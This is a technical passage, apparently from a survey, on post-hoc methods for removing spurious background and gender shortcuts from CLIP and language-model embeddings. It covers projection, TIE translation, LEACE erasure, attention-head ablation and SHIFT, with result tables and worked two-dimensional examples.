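| Zero-shot | 39.6 / 77.3 | 75.9 / 82.3 | 45.3 / 84.4 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| Plain projection | 48.1 / 83.6 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 71.1 / 87.0 |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0 / 78.7 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 68.8 / 84.5 | 76.1 / 86.2 |

One of the two identical entries for plain projection is probably a copying error. Even so, calibration helped in every column. Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapters scored between 8 and 18 points higher in the worst group because they train on labelled images, whereas projection uses no labels.

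### Translation: moving whole groups of embeddings

Projection removes each image's own background component, and with it any information about the bird that lies in the same direction. Lu and colleagues instead move all images with the same background by the same amount. If $u_a$ is the scaled text embedding for background $a$, such as "a photo with a land background", they replace an image embedding $h$ with

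$$h-\lambda_a u_a,\qquad \lambda_a=\mathbb{E}[h\cdot u_a],$$

where the average runs over the images with that background. Differences between images within the group stay as they were. The method, TIE, needs the true background of every image. A variant, TIE*, infers the background by zero-shot classification. Both need a collection of images to estimate the average, though TIE* needs no labels for them.

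Translation makes the prediction worse when the model misidentifies the background. In the two-dimensional example, the average background component has a magnitude of 0.8, so the correct translation moves the waterbird on land from $(-0.8,\,0.6)$ to $(0,\,0.6)$. If the model misclassifies the land as water, translation moves the image in the opposite direction, to $(-1.6,\,0.6)$, and the waterbird score drops from −0.28 to −0.92.

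Lu and colleagues compared the methods on the same models:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 18.1 |
| Calibrated projection | 55.0 | 58.6 | 64.8 | 21.4 | 44.8 | 19.5 |
| RoboShot | 54.4 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 53.3 | 32.8 | 10.9 |
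| TIE*, inferred attribute | 61.2 | 61.6 | 34.1 | 61.1 | 50.2 | 19.8 |
| TIE, true attribute | 71.4 | 78.8 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 52.2 | 20.2 |

TIE's 78.8% with ViT-L/14 is the most impressive figure, but 17 points of it depend on having a background label for each test image, which users rarely have. Lu and colleagues instead trained a small network to recognise backgrounds from 1,000 labelled images, and its predictions worked nearly as well as the true labels.

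No method gained more than about two points on the satellite images, the hardest test, which has 62 classes and covers five regions of the world. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on satellite images for the same task, and their best one reached 50.6% in its worst region. Removing a direction can't help much when the embeddings contain too little information about the classes.

Wording affects these methods too. When Lu and colleagues described each background with a short label instead of a full phrase, TIE* dropped from 61.2% to 56.1% with ViT-B/32 and calibrated projection rose from 55.0% to 64.1%. Which method scores higher therefore depends on the wording, and a user without group labels has no good way to choose it. TIE with true labels varied much less, scoring between 69.6% and 71.4% across three wordings.

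The newer method of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues lowers an image's score for a group when the image's embedding is far from those of typical examples of that group. It requires no training and is meant to preserve zero-shot use, but it needs reference images for every combination of class and background. These images come from a labelled training or validation set. One version infers the backgrounds but still needs class labels.

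*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applies the same idea to models that write about images and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. It attributes part of the problem to patterns in the image embeddings that come from the training captions. The correction finds the main directions in which text embeddings vary and subtracts the image embedding's components along them. This doesn't require anyone to identify a shortcut, but the removed components may include more than spurious information.

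### Erasing a concept with LEACE

With labelled examples of the concept, one can compute the direction to remove instead of inferring it from words. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, gives a formula for this. Let $X$ be an embedding or internal state and $Z$ the concept, such as the background. LEACE finds the function $f$ that changes $X$ as little as possible while removing its covariance with $Z$:

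$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(X)-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(f(X),Z)=0,$$

where $f$ can be any linear map plus a constant. The solution, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, is

$$f(X)=X-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(X-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the embeddings and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Read from right to left, the formula centres the embedding, rescales it so that the embeddings vary equally in all directions, uses $P$ to pick out the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. If the concept has two values and the embeddings already have mean zero and vary equally in all directions, this amounts to removing a single direction, as *MidSteer* (2026) shows for a common way of steering generative models.

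LEACE needs concept labels to fit the formula but not to apply it. Its guarantee, linear guardedness, means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited embeddings with a lower expected loss than one that ignores them (for the usual convex losses). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept. The guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole and does not extend to each class.

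A small example shows why that matters. Let the background be $a=\pm1$ (water or land) and the bird $b=\pm1$ (waterbird or landbird), and let the embedding be simply $(a,b)$. Both kinds of bird are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images, which gives a covariance of 0.9. LEACE then sets the first number to zero and changes the second to $b-0.9a$:

| Image | Share of the data | Bird feature before | Bird feature after |
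|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 1 | 1.9 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | −1 | −1.9 |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | −1 | −0.1 |

The average is now zero on both backgrounds, so no linear classifier can predict the background from the data as a whole. Among waterbirds, however, 0.1 always means water and 1.9 always means land. The common images also lie so close to zero that a little noise would mix up waterbirds and landbirds.

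LEACE changed the bird feature, even though that feature contained no background, because bird and background are correlated in the data. If all four groups had been the same size, the covariance would have been zero and LEACE would have left the bird feature intact. LEACE therefore works most cleanly on balanced groups, which last-layer retraining also requires.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a successor, SPLINCE, which adds a condition that preserves the covariance between the embedding and the task label. This protects the target only if somebody has chosen and labelled a task.

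### Switching off attention heads

Removing a direction changes only the final embedding. With access to the network, one can trace a shortcut to the parts that produce it. In CLIP's vision transformers, many attention heads (units that combine information from different image patches) each add to the final embedding. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), by Gandelsman and colleagues, introduces TextSpan, which finds short texts that describe what each head adds. If a head's texts mostly concern places, the head probably represents location.

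For Waterbirds, the researchers set the direct contributions of such heads to zero and classified the images in the same way as before. This weakened the link between the background and the predicted bird in ViT-L. A person still has to read the descriptions and decide which heads are irrelevant to the task.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports that some internal states represent the background and others represent the association between a background and a kind of bird. Switching off the association would help the birdwatcher without hurting the conservation officer, who still needs the background. But TextSpan's labels don't make clear which of the two a head represents, so a user could easily remove knowledge of the background itself. To test whether that knowledge had been lost, the researchers also had CLIP name the background, and the bird and background together.

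### SHIFT: removing features that a person judges irrelevant

A head can have several functions at once. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal state $x$ into smaller pieces,

$$x\approx\sum_i a_i v_i+b,$$

where the $v_i$ are thousands of learned directions, $b$ is a constant vector and only a few of the activations $a_i$ differ from zero for any one input. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the text contains a woman's name".

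*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and colleagues, uses them in a method called SHIFT:

1. Train a classifier on the internal states of a language model, using labelled examples that may contain a shortcut.
2. Estimate how much each sparse feature affects the classifier's output.
3. Show a person the most influential features, with texts that activate them, and ask which are irrelevant to the task.
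4. Set those features to zero whenever the classifier runs.

Step 1 trains a classifier without changing the language model, and the correction itself needs no training. The test case is Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The classifier learns to recognise a person's occupation from examples in which occupation and gender coincide. Some of the influential features responded to medical or academic terms, while others detected "he" or female names. Removing the gender-related features made the classifier rely less on gender.

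Reweighting would have been useless here, because the training data contain no examples that break the correlation. But a person can tell a feature for medical terms from a feature for female names even if the two always occur together, so human judgement can replace those missing examples for this kind of shortcut.

Later work mostly supports the result and tries to make the judgement less laborious. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model and finds that SHIFT improves a biased classifier on both Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. The scores with and without this judge correlated strongly, at 0.81. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also drops the human judge and removes the features that contribute most to recognising gender, but measuring that contribution requires a balanced dataset. The method in *Scalable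 Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, but people still pick out the gender features by hand.

All these experiments correct a classifier with a fixed list of occupations. In open-ended writing, a feature for female names can be irrelevant in one sentence but needed in the next, where the model has to choose between "he" and "she".

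### Someone still has to name the shortcut

RoboShot, biased prompts and translation all need a description of the shortcut, from a person or a language model. This is a milder form of the problem of naming groups, because a short description replaces a label on every example, and two users of the same model can write different ones. A description doesn't help with shortcuts that nobody suspects. Lu and colleagues show a Waterbirds picture with a prominent watermark, where correcting for a water background left the model's attention on the watermark. The attention moved to the bird only when they named the watermark.

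Interpretability tools can suggest possible shortcuts. *From What to How* splits CLIP's final image representation into 30,000 sparse components and estimates each one's effect on a prediction. It flags components that have a large effect but match none of the expected descriptions, or that matter far more than usual for a particular image. In a study of skin lesions, the method showed that a classifier relied on background features, and correcting this made the classifier more robust. But an unexpected feature isn't necessarily spurious, so someone has to judge whether each flagged feature is relevant to the task.

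Users also need group labels to check whether a correction has worked, as they did with Just Train Twice. With AltCLIP on CelebA, RoboShot raised average accuracy from 82.3% to 86.0% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.7% to 77.2%. Without group labels, users would have seen only the higher average and kept the correction.

### When the removed direction carries core information

A text-derived direction rarely isolates the background. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the prompts produce $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which contains more bird than background. The misclassified waterbird on land has $v\cdot u=0$, so the correction leaves it unchanged and still misclassified. A waterbird on water becomes $(0.22,\,-0.17)$, and its waterbird score falls from 1.0 to 0.08, which is barely enough to classify it correctly.

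Image generators have a related problem. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) finds that a standard method for erasing one concept also degrades others, especially correlated ones, even though the method is explicitly designed to preserve them.

Projection can delete a feature, a risk that reweighting avoids by breaking the link between bird and background while keeping both features. Projection also can't add a fact the model never learned.

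### Other tasks and other shortcuts

After the correction with $u=(1,\,0)$, every image has a background component of zero. This suits the birdwatcher, but the conservation officer can no longer search by background. The original embeddings still exist, so each user can apply a different correction or none. As long as users make that choice themselves, post-hoc correction avoids the conflict between tasks that makes it hard to define groups for pretraining.

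The conflict returns when a provider applies the same correction for every user. Chuang and colleagues adapted their method to image generators, applying the same matrix to every prompt to make the people in the pictures more diverse. A matrix that shrinks the difference between "male doctor" and "female doctor" could also weaken an explicit request for one of them.

Post-hoc correction also has the Whac-A-Mole problem, but without the same solution. If a helpful background has been offsetting the effect of a misleading watermark, a user who corrects only for the background can make a correct prediction wrong, just as a developer can by balancing only the backgrounds.

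The main benchmarks for these methods, Waterbirds and CelebA, can't reveal such a failure because each measures accuracy across one known spurious attribute, the same one the corrections target. A high worst-group score after RoboShot or translation is good evidence that the model relies less on that attribute, but it gives almost no information about what the model relies on instead.
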